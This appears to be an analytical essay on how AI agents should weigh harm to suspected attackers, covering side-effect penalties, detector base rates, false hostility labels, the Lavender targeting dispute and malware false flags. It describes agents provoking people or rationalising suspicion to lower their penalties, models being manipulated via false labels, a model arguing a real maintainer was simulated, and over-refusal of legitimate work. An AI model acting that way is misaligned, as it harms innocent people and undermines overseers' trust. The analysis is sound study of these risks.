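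Turner's non-obstruction test compares how well people can achieve their goals with an AI switched on and with it switched off, but only for a chosen set of goals. Turner imagines an AI that is especially good at helping people paint things blue, makes them somewhat better at many other things, and prevents torture. This AI passes the test as long as torture is not in the set.

In another of Turner's examples, an AI lets people correct it only if it knows that they do not want to maximise torture. This design excludes people instead of a goal, and Turner adds that it is acceptable if the AI's beliefs are accurate. If the AI wrongly suspects its designer of wanting to maximise torture, she can no longer correct it at all. The first AI does not have to judge her, because it prevents torture regardless of who she is.

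Alamdari and colleagues' reward for preserving options can give unwelcome options a negative weight, so that the agent gains by making them unavailable rather than just ignoring them. In their example, the agent might build a fence to keep deer out of a vegetable garden.

A negative weight on an option is safer than one on an attacker's welfare, because the option is either available or not. Once a fence has removed a deer's harmful option, the agent has nothing more to gain from that weight. But the agent could also stop the deer by shooting it. Suppose the deer can also graze in the wood and drink from a stream, and the agent loses 2 points by building the fence and 1 by shooting the deer.

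| Weight of eating the garden | Weight of each other option | Do nothing | Build a fence | Shoot the deer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1 | −3 | **0** | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | **2** | 0 | −1 |
| −5 | 0 | −5 | −2 | **−1** |

The agent builds the fence without being asked only if it gives negative weight to the deer's goal of eating from the garden and positive weight to the deer's other goals. If it gives the eating goal zero weight, it builds the fence only when someone asks for one, and the penalty does not discourage this.

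Zero is the better default. Unless the agent's job is to guard a particular garden, a negative weight would make it clingy.

The criterion in the example also needs changing before anyone applies it to people. Alamdari and colleagues suggest a negative weight for options that end in states the acting agent does not like. This covers the deer's options, though the deer is just hungry, and it would also cover those of a colleague who wants the same meeting room as the agent's principal.

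### Money, vans and passwords

Locking the storeroom works well in the example because it blocks only one goal. Money, tools and internet access serve almost any goal, so an AI that protects them for good purposes also protects them for bad ones.

Suppose the burglar came in a van that the agent can disable. Disabling it would reduce his chance of completing the burglary from 9 to 2, but also his chance of getting home from 10 to 6, of seeing a doctor from 8 to 4, and of doing his day job as a plumber from 10 to 3. Even with burglary excluded, the penalty is 4 + 4 + 7 = 15, far more than the 5 points for stopping him, so the burglary goes ahead if the agent has no other way to intervene.

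That may be right for a van, but the same calculation would protect a laboratory that someone intends to use for making poison. The more uses a thing has, the less excluding one of them matters. If something serves 1,000 goals equally well, excluding one reduces the penalty for taking it away by 0.1%.

A reason to take it away has to come from the victims, who are protected parties as well. An agent responsible for their safety should restrict the resource if

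p · L > G

where p is how much the restriction lowers the chance of the harm, L is the victims' loss and G is the loss to harmless goals. Disabling the van lowers the chance of a burglary by 70 percentage points. If the company would lose 20 points, that comes to 14, slightly less than the 15 points of harm to the burglar's other goals. If the threat were a poisoning with a loss of 1,000, the result would be 700, and the agent should act.

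The agent can often avoid the conflict by restricting less. It can block one payment instead of freezing an account, or hold the van in the car park until the guard has looked inside.

### Telling one goal from another

Excluding a harmful goal for everybody avoids the need to judge individuals, but only as long as the AI can block that goal without blocking harmless ones.

Suppose employees also use the storeroom at night, and being able to enter is worth 6 points to them. If the person at the door is 90% likely to be an employee, locking it has an expected penalty of 5.4 points. The 10% chance of stopping a burglary is worth only 0.5 points, so the agent leaves the door open. If the person is 90% likely to be a burglar, the expected penalty is 0.6 points and the expected reward is 2.5, after subtracting the 2 points for locking the door, so the agent locks it. The agent therefore still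 has to guess what this person wants, although a wrong guess only keeps an employee out of the storeroom and does not stop them going home.

The guess can be difficult because theft and ordinary work may look the same on camera. Someone carrying a laptop out of a storeroom could be stealing it or taking it home with permission. To tell which, the agent needs to know who owns the laptop and what the owner has agreed to.

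To exclude harmful goals, a designer who protects welfare instead of options also has to know how much each goal contributes to a person's total value. A value function gives only the total. If a security hole is worth 6 points to someone, the designer can't tell from that number whether the person wants to steal files or recover their own photographs. Goodin similarly complains that theorists usually reduce a person's preferences to numbers and rankings without asking what lies behind them.

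### Who writes the list

Harsanyi admits he has no general criterion for which preferences to exclude. He mentions Leonard Nelson, a German philosopher who thought we must respect only legitimate interests but never clearly defined them. Harsanyi writes that a satisfactory theory of legitimate interests would be a major step forward, but leaves it for another occasion.

Excluding only malicious goals is too narrow, because the AI would still protect the burglar's goal of stealing. But if it excluded every goal that harms others, it would protect whoever was there first. It would exclude the goals of a new café that takes customers from the old one, a successful job applicant who disappoints the rest, and a journalist who exposes a fraud and may ruin the people behind it.

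A better test for burglary is whether achieving the goal means taking something that belongs to someone else. But this test relies on property rights. At least for theft, then, Goodin's plan to clean up preferences before turning to rights does not work, because the designer needs the rights to know which preferences to clean up.

The designer could copy the list of excluded goals from criminal law, following Lewin and Trumbull's view that criminal conduct has no social value. An advantage is that the list is public and neither the agent nor its developer wrote it. But laws can be unjust. Until the US Supreme Court decided *Loving v. Virginia* in 1967, American states could forbid interracial marriage, and an agent with such a list would have given no weight to an interracial couple's wish to marry.

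Miceli uses civil disobedience to raise the same problem. Lawmakers write the majority's morality into law, and people in the minority sometimes break a law to show that it is wrong. Anyone who ignores all offenders' gains has to ignore these protesters' gains too. Miceli concludes that such cases are a real difficulty for the view that offenders' gains should not count, because the protesters have moral reasons of their own.

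Developers' own interests could also influence the list. Turner sets aside goals that seem silly, such as the goal that nobody ever activates an AI, because any AI would obstruct it. This is reasonable in a mathematical definition, but people who campaign against AI want something quite similar, and an AI company might be too quick to call their goal silly or antisocial.

### Whether a measure can do without values

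Some researchers hoped to avoid these choices with a measure of impact that does not depend on what anybody values. Victoria Krakovna, who helped develop several such measures, said on the podcast AXRP that a measure probably cannot be both value-free and useful. She credited this point to the researcher Rohin Shah.

Daniel Filan, the interviewer, had given the example of a butterfly whose wingbeats change the weather worldwide a year later. Deliberately steering a hurricane into a city also changes the weather, but only the hurricane seems to be a side effect worth penalising, and the obvious difference is that people care about the hurricane. Krakovna mentioned Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, which matters only if someone had a use for that particular water. She was not sure how good the example was, but she accepted the general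 point.

A stronger claim, which nobody has proved, is that no measure can be value-free, prevent every catastrophe and still let an AI do useful work. Defenders of value-free measures reply that critics have yet to describe a catastrophe that such a measure would rate as low impact. That may be a fair reply if the worry is an AI seizing power, which would affect almost every goal people have.

Goal-neutral measures, including the one Heitzig and Potham propose, do not help with burglary because they take no account of what the goals are. Suppose one room contains only laptops that a burglar could steal, and another contains only bandages that a nurse could fetch. Swapping the burglar's goal with the nurse's cannot change the result, so locking either room incurs the same penalty.

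Krakovna suggests that designers could include human preferences by weighting options differently or through how the measure describes the world. One objection is that an agent that must learn people's values anyway might as well learn all of them and do without a separate penalty. She is uncertain about this, but thinks a separate penalty might make the reward easier to interpret. For instance, people could read a list of excluded goals and object to an entry.

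The list can also be much shorter than a description of everything people value. If the designer forgets to list a harmful goal, the AI incurs a penalty for blocking it, but the task reward or the victims' losses may outweigh that penalty. If the designer excludes a harmless goal, the penalty no longer protects anyone who pursues it. It is therefore better to exclude only goals that almost everyone condemns, such as torture, murder, and theft where nobody seriously disputes who owns the property.

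## How sure the agent must be that someone is hostile

An agent can rarely be certain that someone is an attacker. If it acts on suspicion, it will sometimes harm innocent people, and if it waits for proof, some attacks will succeed. People also deliberately mislabel others as attackers, but honest mistakes alone would be a problem, mainly because attackers are rare.

Suppose 10,000 people use a server and 1% of them are hostile. A detector catches 95% of the hostile users and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent ones. It flags 95 of the 100 hostile users, but also 495 of the 9,900 innocent users, so about 84% of the people it flags are innocent.

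If half the users were hostile, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A designer who tests it on equal numbers of attackers and ordinary users will trust its alarms far too much. Catching all 100 attackers would hardly help, since 83% of the flagged users would still be innocent. But cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% would make about 90% of alarms correct.

A second check also helps. If another detector of the same quality examines the 590 flagged users and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, about 90 attackers and 25 innocent people remain flagged, so 78% of them are hostile. But two detectors that read the same log files will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second one adds much less.

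### False alarms from language models

Language models can have false-alarm rates well above 5%. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines 2,390 requests for help from a sanctioned cyber-defence competition, so all were legitimate. The models refused 12.2% overall. The rate was 6.6% for an open-source model, 10.2% for a frontier model and 19.5% for a safety-focused model.

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", but only 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. The difference persisted even when the user said they had authorisation. Such words are poor evidence of hostility because network defenders need them as much as attackers do. But anyone can claim to have authorisation, so if a model accepted every such claim, attackers could easily get help by lying.

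The sample included no attackers, so the results don't show how well the models distinguish attackers from legitimate users. Suppose a model refused 95% of malicious requests and 12.2% of legitimate ones, and 1% of all requests were malicious. About 93% of the requests it refused would then be legitimate.

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measures how often models refuse harmless tasks when the prompt assigns them a persona from a particular social group. The average refusal rate was 1.4% for judging how two sentences relate logically and 14.7% for rating how offensive a text is. On the second task, the rate ranged from 0% to 87% depending on the model. These refusals show how much false alarms can vary with the task and the model, though they are not judgements about the user. A designer therefore can't assume that a rate measured in one setting holds in another.

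### Where to set the threshold

How much suspicion is enough depends on what the agent is about to do. Let p be the probability that someone is hostile, H the harm the action would do to them if they are innocent, and B the harm it would prevent if they are hostile. Assume that an attacker's own loss doesn't count, because it is no more than the attacker is liable to. The agent should then act if

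p · B > (1 − p) · H

which means whenever p is greater than H / (H + B). If H is 9 and B is 1, the threshold is 90%, because it takes nine correct decisions to make up for one mistake. If the two numbers are the other way round, the threshold is 10%. A user flagged by the detector above is 16% likely to be hostile, which is enough for the second action but nowhere near enough for the first.

This calculation treats harming an innocent person as no worse than failing to prevent an equal harm. If the designer thinks causing the harm is five times worse, the 9 becomes 45 and the threshold rises to about 98%.

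The alternative is a fixed standard of proof for every action, like "beyond reasonable doubt" in a criminal trial. Lazar's *In dubious battle* rejects a fixed standard for killing under uncertainty and endorses the approach based on decision theory, which weighs possible outcomes by their probability. A fixed standard gives strange results when the stakes vary. With a standard of 95%, an agent that was 94% sure that someone was hostile could not log them out for a minute to prevent a city-wide power cut.

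The calculation can also go wrong when B is very large. If B is 100 times H, the threshold falls just below 1%, and the agent would act against every user of the server before looking at any evidence. It would harm 9,900 innocent people for a total benefit only slightly greater than the harm. So, as with the capped exemption, the estimate of the danger should not come only from the agent.

### Three ways to treat a suspect

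The threshold applies to a single action, but an agent can usually choose among several. In the earlier example of theft from the shared server, where the owner could lose 20 points, the agent might only suspect the user. Its options would be the same. Ending the session works half the time and the user loses 1 point, suspending the account for a week works 95% of the time and the user loses 6, and deleting the account always works but the user loses 106.

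A designer could reduce the suspect's protection in three ways:

- **Cut-off:** the suspect's losses count in full below a probability of 90% and not at all from 90% upwards.
- **Smooth weight:** the agent multiplies the suspect's losses by 1 − p.
- **Reversibility:** the agent multiplies losses it can reverse by 1 − p, but always counts irreversible ones in full.

The table shows what the agent does under each rule if it maximises the owner's expected benefit minus the suspect's weighted loss. In the table, only deletion counts as irreversible, and the cap on how much harm an attacker may suffer is left out.

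| Probability that the user is the thief | Cut-off | Smooth weight | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 20% | End the session | End the session | End the session |
| 50% | End the session | Suspend | Suspend |
| 92% | Delete | Suspend | Suspend |
| 99.5% | Delete | Delete | Suspend |

The cut-off is simple, but it makes a tiny difference in probability matter too much. If the agent is 89% sure that the user is hostile, the user loses access for a week, but at 90% they lose all their files.

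The smooth weight uses the same arithmetic as the threshold, since (1 − p) · H is the expected harm to an innocent person. Each measure therefore has its own threshold, and the agent ends the session when p is above 9%, suspends the account above 36% and deletes it only above 99%. Lazar's *Risky Killing* gives some philosophical support for this kind of rule, because it ties how wrong it is to kill someone to the probability that they are not liable.

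The reversibility rule differs from the smooth weight only when the agent is almost certain. Deleting the account instead of suspending it then saves the owner about 1 more point, which is too little to justify relying on the agent's estimate. An agent that reports 99.5% confidence may be right only 97% of the time, and at 97% deletion is a bad choice even under the smooth weight. A wrongly suspended user can also complain and get the account back, which lets the agent's designers discover the mistake.

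An agent that counts irreversible harm in full may still cause it. If deleting the account were the only way to prevent a loss of 200 points, the agent would do so once it was more than 53% sure that the suspect was hostile, compared with 35% under the smooth weight. Allowing irreversible harm is useful if someone is about to kill people and only drastic measures will stop them. A designer who wants to guarantee that the agent never irreversibly harms a suspect needs a fixed prohibition instead.

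Reversible measures can also do lasting damage. Someone who can't log in for a week may miss a deadline, and the agent should count that part of the loss as irreversible. Small measures add up too. With a 5% false-alarm rate and independent errors, an innocent person who passes the detector once a day has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. If the errors are not independent, they fall repeatedly on a smaller group of people.

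### Groups that attract suspicion

The smooth weight has a worse problem if the designer applies it to everything the agent does. Suppose two offices have 1,000 users each. The agent thinks each user in the first office is 2% likely to be hostile, and each user in the second 12%. It has to take one office's server offline for repairs. Each user in the first office would lose 5 points if their server went offline, and each user in the second would lose 5.5.

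If everyone counts in full, the losses are 5,000 points for the first office and 5,500 for the second, so the agent should choose the first. With the smooth weight, the losses are 4,900 and 4,840, so it chooses the second. Even if the estimates are correct, 880 people in the second office are innocent, and all of them lose some protection because of the other 120. Together, the 880 lose as much protection as if the agent had ignored about 106 of them completely.

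The repairs don't stop any attack, so suspicion shouldn't matter here. Even a known attacker is liable only to harm that helps stop the threat. The designer should therefore apply the discount only to defensive measures and otherwise count everyone in full.

This still leaves defence itself unfair. Under the smooth weight, everyone in the second office is closer to a suspension. A cut-off protects the whole office until there is evidence against a particular person, but that person loses protection on less evidence than someone in the first office would. Before the agent can be 90% sure that a user in the first office is hostile, the user has to do something 441 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an innocent person, compared with 66 times in the second office.

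### Reasonable mistakes

Philosophers disagree about whether a reasonable but false belief that someone is hostile *justifies* defensive harm or only *excuses* it. A justified action is permissible, whereas an excused action wrongs the victim even though the person who did it is not to blame. If the defender has only an excuse, the victim may be entitled to fight back and to receive compensation.

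Bolinger's *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense* compares two cases. In the first, Alex follows Dahlia down a dark street, stops when she stops, and rushes at her in an alley. She tasers him, but he only meant to scare her. In the second, an extremely reliable source tells a dignitary that Alishan is an assassin. When Alishan comes to shake hands, the dignitary tasers him, but the source was wrong. Most people think that Alishan has a complaint and Alex does not, although the dignitary may have had better evidence than Dahlia.

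So a high probability can't be what makes a mistake permissible. Bolinger's explanation is that people owe one another a fair division of the risk of unjust harm. If everyone decides for themselves when to use force, those who care least about hurting innocent people will be safest from attack. Mistaken harm will also fall mostly on groups that others already fear. In several experiments Bolinger cites, people judged whether someone in a picture was holding a weapon. They mistakenly reported a weapon more often when the person was black and missed more weapons when the person was white.

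She proposes that society treat certain kinds of behaviour, such as aiming a gun at someone, as signals of aggression. A defender may act on such a signal if there is no evidence against it and they can't reasonably get better evidence. People must know that the behaviour counts as a signal, and must normally be able to avoid it without giving up too much. Being black in a white neighbourhood obviously fails this test. Wearing a hoodie fails it too, because people shouldn't have to give up part of their culture to be safe. Alishan couldn't have avoided the false report about him, so it doesn't make the dignitary's mistake permissible.

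Some people will still be unlucky under this rule. If a villain forces someone to aim a gun, a defender who doesn't know this may shoot. Bolinger accepts this because defenders can't see other people's reasons, and a rule that depended on those reasons would give them no guidance.

An agent guarding a server could treat logging in with a colleague's password as a signal of hostility if the login page warns people not to do it, but it should not treat working at night from an unusual country as one. A detector that combines hundreds of weak correlations into a score also fails Bolinger's test, however accurate it is, because innocent people can't know what to avoid. Attackers can avoid published signals too, so Bolinger looks for behaviour that real aggressors have their own reasons to engage in. A thief, for instance, may use someone else's password because they need a way into the server.

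An agent usually has less excuse than Dahlia for acting on a signal alone, because it can often check a log, ask the user or pause a download while it finds out more.

The law also needs a rule for which mistakes to accept. Holroyd and Picinali's *Implicit Bias, Self-Defence, and the Reasonable Person* explains that in American law, the test is whether a reasonable person would have believed that force was necessary. In English law, the defender only has to have genuinely believed this, though if the belief was unreasonable, that is evidence that the defender didn't really hold it. The American test suits an AI agent better, for the same reason as the objective test in *Robinson*, but it gives little protection against a bias so common that a reasonable person might share it.

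Designers don't have to settle whether a reasonable mistake is justified or excused. In training, they can penalise the agent for all harm to innocent people, however strong the evidence of hostility was. The expected penalty is then (1 − p) · H, as in the threshold calculation. If they waived the penalty for reasonable mistakes, the agent would have no reason to keep collecting evidence once it had enough for a mistake to look reasonable.

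### When in doubt, a civilian

Under the laws of war, armies must distinguish civilians from combatants and may attack only combatants and other military targets. According to *Who Counts as a Combatant* (2025), the United States recognises this duty as customary international law, which binds countries whether or not they have joined a particular treaty. Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to consider a person a civilian if there is doubt.

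The United States has not ratified the protocol, so the dispute there is about whether customary law contains the same presumption. From 2015, the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* said that it did not. An article on Just Security argued that this position rested on legal errors, including improper citation of sources. The department reversed its position in 2023.

*2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a series of posts on the West Point website Articles of War, includes criticism of the reversal. One post questions whether the presumption is customary law and whether adopting it was wise. Another praises the other revisions but objects to this one. The treaty's wording adds to the dispute because, as a third post points out, it requires attackers to "consider" people civilians when their status is in doubt, but to "presume" that objects such as houses are civilian.

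If any doubt were enough to presume that someone is a civilian, armies could hardly attack anyone who wasn't in uniform. Articles of War describes a proposal that would apply this presumption in any of three situations: the commander has little or no reason to think the person is an enemy, most of the evidence points to civilian status, or the commander is "not fairly confident" that the person is a lawful target. The last condition is the strictest, so it would decide most difficult cases. But if "fairly confident" meant 70%, as many as three in ten people attacked at that level of confidence would be civilians.

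The presumption is a kind of cut-off. It gives full protection to someone who is 40% likely to be a combatant, and it prevents an army from discounting the lives of a whole population because some of its members are fighters. Above the cut-off, however, a person's safety depends on how accurate the army's estimates are.

### Lavender

A disputed example of such estimates comes from Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) reported that the Israeli military had used an AI system of that name to mark people as potential bombing targets. The report relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that the system scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, it had marked about 37,000 people.

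According to these officers, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the marked people by hand and found that 90% were members. The army then let officers act on the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to check that the person was a man. That check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civilian.

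This 90% is the share of marked people who were members, so it already reflects how rare members are in the population and is not comparable to the imaginary detector's 95%. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been wrongly marked. The officers said the people marked by mistake included police officers, relatives of militants, people with the same name as a militant, and people using a phone that had belonged to one.

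The real error rate may have been higher. One officer told Abraham that when the army ran short of targets, it attacked people with lower scores. A sample taken at one cut-off doesn't establish the error rate at a lower one. If 90% of the first 10,000 people on a list are members but only 60% of the next 5,000 are, the share of members in the whole list drops to 80%. Another source said that the training data included civil defence workers, which would make the system more likely to mark civilians with similar patterns of communication. The error rate also leaves out family members and neighbours killed in the same strikes, whose deaths are a matter of proportionality.

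The military rejected this account. It said it used no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence (Meyer, 2024, *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war*). Its statement, quoted in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, added that the database was "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The military also said that an analyst had to examine each target independently.

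The dispute resumed in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary that draws on 24 anonymous members of the Israeli military and intelligence services, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). Ben Kimon (2026) reported in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* that the military again denied that AI selected its targets. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak about an analysis of Lavender, concludes that the system violates international humanitarian law.

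Human Rights Watch (2024) had no access to Lavender but examined a presentation by an Israeli officer about the same or a closely related technology. That system learns from people already suspected of being militants and searches for others who resemble them. A book by the head of the intelligence unit involved suggests that grounds for suspicion could include belonging to a chat group with a suspect or changing phones repeatedly. People in a war zone change phones for many innocent reasons, so repeated phone changes would fail Bolinger's test for a signal.

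Human Rights Watch concludes that such scores create a presumption that people are targets, when the law requires the opposite. It also says that a human makes the final decision to attack, and that officers reportedly set the score above which someone can become a target. So the military could be right that no machine makes the decision, even if the scores largely determine who dies. Whether they do depends on how carefully people check them, which the two sides dispute.

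One officer defended the system to Abraham by saying that a statistical mechanism was more trustworthy than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This may be true, but the army could have compared the system with a calm analyst who had an hour for each case. With a 90% chance that someone is a member, the threshold formula permits killing them only if killing an innocent person is less than nine times as bad as the harm that killing a real member would prevent. It is very hard to believe that this condition holds for a low-ranking member asleep at home.

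## False hostility labels and who gains from them

Some people will wrongly look hostile even if nobody intends it. But once a hostility label reduces someone's protection, anyone who wants that person harmed has a reason to produce one. The smooth weight multiplies a suspect's losses by one minus the probability that they are hostile, so if a false label raises that probability by Δ, the penalty for harming the suspect by H points falls by Δ · H.

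A principal can use a false hostility label to turn an agent against a rival, and an attacker can use one to turn the agent against a victim. The agent also gains, because the label lowers its side-effect penalty.

### Principals with rivals

Suppose a shop owner asks her agent to report a competitor to an online marketplace for fraud. The marketplace suspends sellers before investigating, so the report would gain her 8 points and the competitor would lose 20. If the agent counts the competitor's loss in full, the report scores −12 and the agent declines. The owner then adds that the competitor is a scammer who preys on honest sellers. If the agent now thinks this is 80% likely, the penalty drops from 20 to 4, the report scores 4, and the agent sends it.

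The owner may be sincere, since people in a quarrel often believe that the other side is to blame. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested how models respond when they hear only one side. They took 1,000 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only cases where the forum had cleared the person asking. Each model judged the original story and a version told by the person at fault. DeepSeek cleared both narrators in 43% of the pairs in its consumer app and in 82.3% through its developer interface.

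The models could clear the narrator without calling the other person an attacker, and they had to give a bare verdict without asking questions. Still, an agent that readily believes its principal is innocent may be easily persuaded that someone else is guilty. If both parties to a quarrel have their own agents, each agent could treat the other party as the attacker.

Companies may have little commercial reason to correct this. Fortune (2026) reported on a study in *Science* in which all 11 leading AI systems tested were too agreeable to some degree. Users preferred chatbots that justified their convictions and trusted them more.

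A principal who controls how an agent works can also change who is protected without labeling anyone hostile. In Isaac Asimov's novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), robots may not injure human beings. But the people of the planet Solaria have programmed their robots to count only those who speak with a Solarian accent as human, so the robots attack other people who land there. An inspector who read only the rule against injuring humans would find nothing wrong with these robots. Designers therefore need to protect the definition of a protected party from tampering as carefully as they protect the penalty itself.

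### Does it matter to a model who the target is?

The best test would repeat a harmful request and change only whether the target is guilty of something. Few if any studies seem to have done this, but several come close.

*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats toxic requests with different demographic groups as the target. In one example, a model refuses to produce stereotypes about Mexican people but produces them about French people. So the target's identity can affect whether a model complies, even though belonging to a group doesn't make someone guilty.

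Moral language can also influence models. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) reports that social framing alone can shift models' moral judgements, including in harmful directions. *Moral Combat* (2026) found that models complied with harmful requests more often when the requests appealed to morality.

*Outraged AI* (2025) compares how people and four language models punish players who divide money unfairly. The models punished more often than people did and were less sensitive to the cost of punishing. People punished more as the split became more unfair, whereas the models' punishment jumped as soon as the split changed from 15–15 to 16–14 and stayed about as high up to 20–10. If newer models behave similarly, someone who wants a rival punished may only need to report a minor offence that really happened, rather than invent a serious crime.

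There is also evidence that models often resist moral arguments. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked 18 model configurations for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd, illegitimate or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of 14,650 requests. They usually discussed the reason for breaking the rule, but often refused anyway. This is some reassurance for people a user calls wrongdoers, though breaking a rule is different from harming a person. It is less reassuring for someone an unjust authority has labelled hostile, because a model that defers to the authority's rules may refuse to help them.

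Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, offer a method that could provide the missing test. They had one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, compare pairs of goals by importance and pairs of harms by severity, and turned the answers into two scales. Then they asked whether it would commit a given harm to preserve a given goal. A formula that added the two scales explained more than half of the variation in choices not used to fit it.

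Researchers could repeat this with innocent and guilty targets. If guilt works like a lower caring coefficient, the same harm should rank lower on the severity scale when the target is guilty. They would also need to distinguish refusals from runs where the model never reached a decision. In Jaipersaud and Creager's simulated office tasks, undecided runs were the main reason harmful actions were rare.

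### Attackers who frame somebody else

On 9 February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted thousands of computers during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Within days, research teams found features in the malware that they associated with hackers in China, Russia and North Korea, according to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*.

The most convincing clue pointed to Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea. Most programs built with Microsoft's programming tools contain a hidden record of which tools were used. According to Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's research site, the record in the part of Olympic Destroyer that wiped files was identical to one in earlier Lazarus malware, which suggested that the same people had built both.

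The researchers noticed the match on 13 February, but it seemed too good to be true, so they did not publicly link the attack to anyone. They found that the record did not fit the program. The record described a program built mainly with a 1990s version of Microsoft's tools, but the program referred to a file that did not exist then and contained startup code from the 2010 version. Somebody had copied the record from Lazarus. The researchers also found another copy of the wiping program, apparently built soon after the attack, in which the record was genuine. They think the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to fake it.

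Vitaly Kamluk, a Kaspersky researcher, was too pessimistic when he said that attribution was "getting impossible" (The Japan Times, 2018). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) reports that American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers in October 2020 over this and other attacks. The charges are not convictions. Prosecutors said that Russia had tried to blame North Korea, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russian intelligence officers charged by US for cyberattacks*.

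Forgery limits how much any clue can prove. Suppose a fingerprint appears in every attack by one group, and one in 20 attacks by others contains a forged copy. Finding the fingerprint multiplies the odds that the group is responsible by at most 20, which would raise a 10% probability to 69%. The more investigators trust a clue, the more reason attackers have to forge it. Similar code is weak evidence even without forgery. Cisco Talos, another team that analysed the malware, points out that different attackers may take code from the same source.

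Pretending to be a victim is easier than forging a fingerprint. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) asked models to rate people's moral character on a nine-point scale. In cases of minor harm, describing someone as a victim raised the rating by 0.5 points (DeepSeek V3.1) to 1.9 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash). People show the same bias, usually to a similar or smaller degree. *Directed Social Regard* (2026) notes, in a discussion of moral psychology, that compassion for victims often comes with anger at whoever harmed them. An attacker who complains first may therefore gain sympathy and direct suspicion at the real victim.

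### Agents that provoke people

An agent can produce a false label without anyone else's help. Suppose it is about to cause a harm of 10 to someone who is certainly harmless. The penalty is 10. If it first spends 3 points on provoking the person, and their reaction raises the estimated probability of hostility to 0.8, the total is

3 + (1 − 0.8) · 10 = 5

The agent ends up 5 points better off, although the person suffers at least as much as before. In general, the agent gains from provocation whenever it loses fewer than Δ · H points by provoking the person. For a harm of 100, that limit is 80 points.

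A person's reaction to the agent's action could raise the estimated probability that they are hostile, either because they have become hostile or because the detector misclassifies an innocent response. For example, suppose 1% of a server's users are hostile. Hostile users make repeated login attempts 90% of the time, and innocent users normally do so 2% of the time. Someone who makes repeated attempts is then 31% likely to be hostile. But if the agent has just locked everyone out, perhaps 60% of innocent users will also keep trying. The probability is then 1.5%, and a detector that doesn't account for the lockout will overestimate it by a factor of about 20.

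An agent that makes its own estimates could skip the provocation and talk itself into an estimate of 0.8, for a total penalty of 2. Models can reason toward convenient conclusions, as Mythos 5 did when it argued unsoundly that a real maintainer was simulated. In a 1974 story by Asimov, two robots try to work out which humans deserve obedience and conclude that they themselves deserve it most.

*Social Priors* (2026) gives another reason not to leave the estimate to the agent. A model trained to be antisocial attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the original model and the other trained versions. It was also less helpful than the original with harmless requests and more helpful with malicious ones. So a model willing to exploit people may be the most likely to see them as hostile.

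### Starting a fight in order to win it

Self-defence law has long had to deal with people who provoke an attack so that they can respond with force. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal law from the American Law Institute, deadly force is not justified as self-defence if the person using it provoked the attack in the same encounter in order to kill or seriously injure the other person. Wisconsin has a similar rule that applies even if the provocation was lawful.

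People who start a fight without such a plan do not always lose the right to defend themselves. In many American states, they can regain it by withdrawing and making this clear to the other person. English courts may also allow a claim of self-defence if the other person's response was so disproportionate that the roles were effectively reversed.

A side-effect penalty can adapt these rules by using the current estimate that the person is hostile or the probability that they would have been hostile if the agent had done nothing, whichever is lower. The next table applies this to the earlier example, with the lower-penalty course in bold.

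| How the agent weighs the person's losses | Penalty without provocation | Provocation cost plus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| By the current estimate | 10 | **5** |
| By the current estimate, but never below one half | 10 | **8** |
| As if the agent had done nothing | **10** | 13 |

The last rule removes the incentive but is too strict in some cases. An employee whose fraud an agent reports might retaliate by trying to delete the company's files. Because he would not have attacked without the report, the rule would count his losses in full, as though the agent had goaded him. The law avoids this partly by considering purpose. A designer can do the same by recalculating the agent's reward without the discount for hostility. Reporting the fraud would still be worthwhile, but giving up 3 points to annoy somebody would not. This test requires an explicit reward, which a language model working on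 written instructions does not have.

Someone the agent has provoked may still be dangerous, and the agent can stop them, but it has to weigh their losses against those of the people it is protecting.

### Safeguards and what they cost in an emergency

A designer can also make false labels harder to produce or less useful. Most of these safeguards slow the agent down or restrict it, which is a drawback if an attack is real and fast. In the shared-server theft example, suppose the theft lasts ten minutes and the owner loses 2 points per minute. An innocent user would lose 6 points if their account were suspended for a week.

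If someone else fixes the hostility labels before the agent starts work, the agent gains nothing by provoking people or persuading itself that they are hostile. But a colleague who starts stealing at noon is still labelled harmless, so the agent may respond too weakly if the owner has little at stake. Fixed labels also don't protect people from whoever writes them, as on Solaria.

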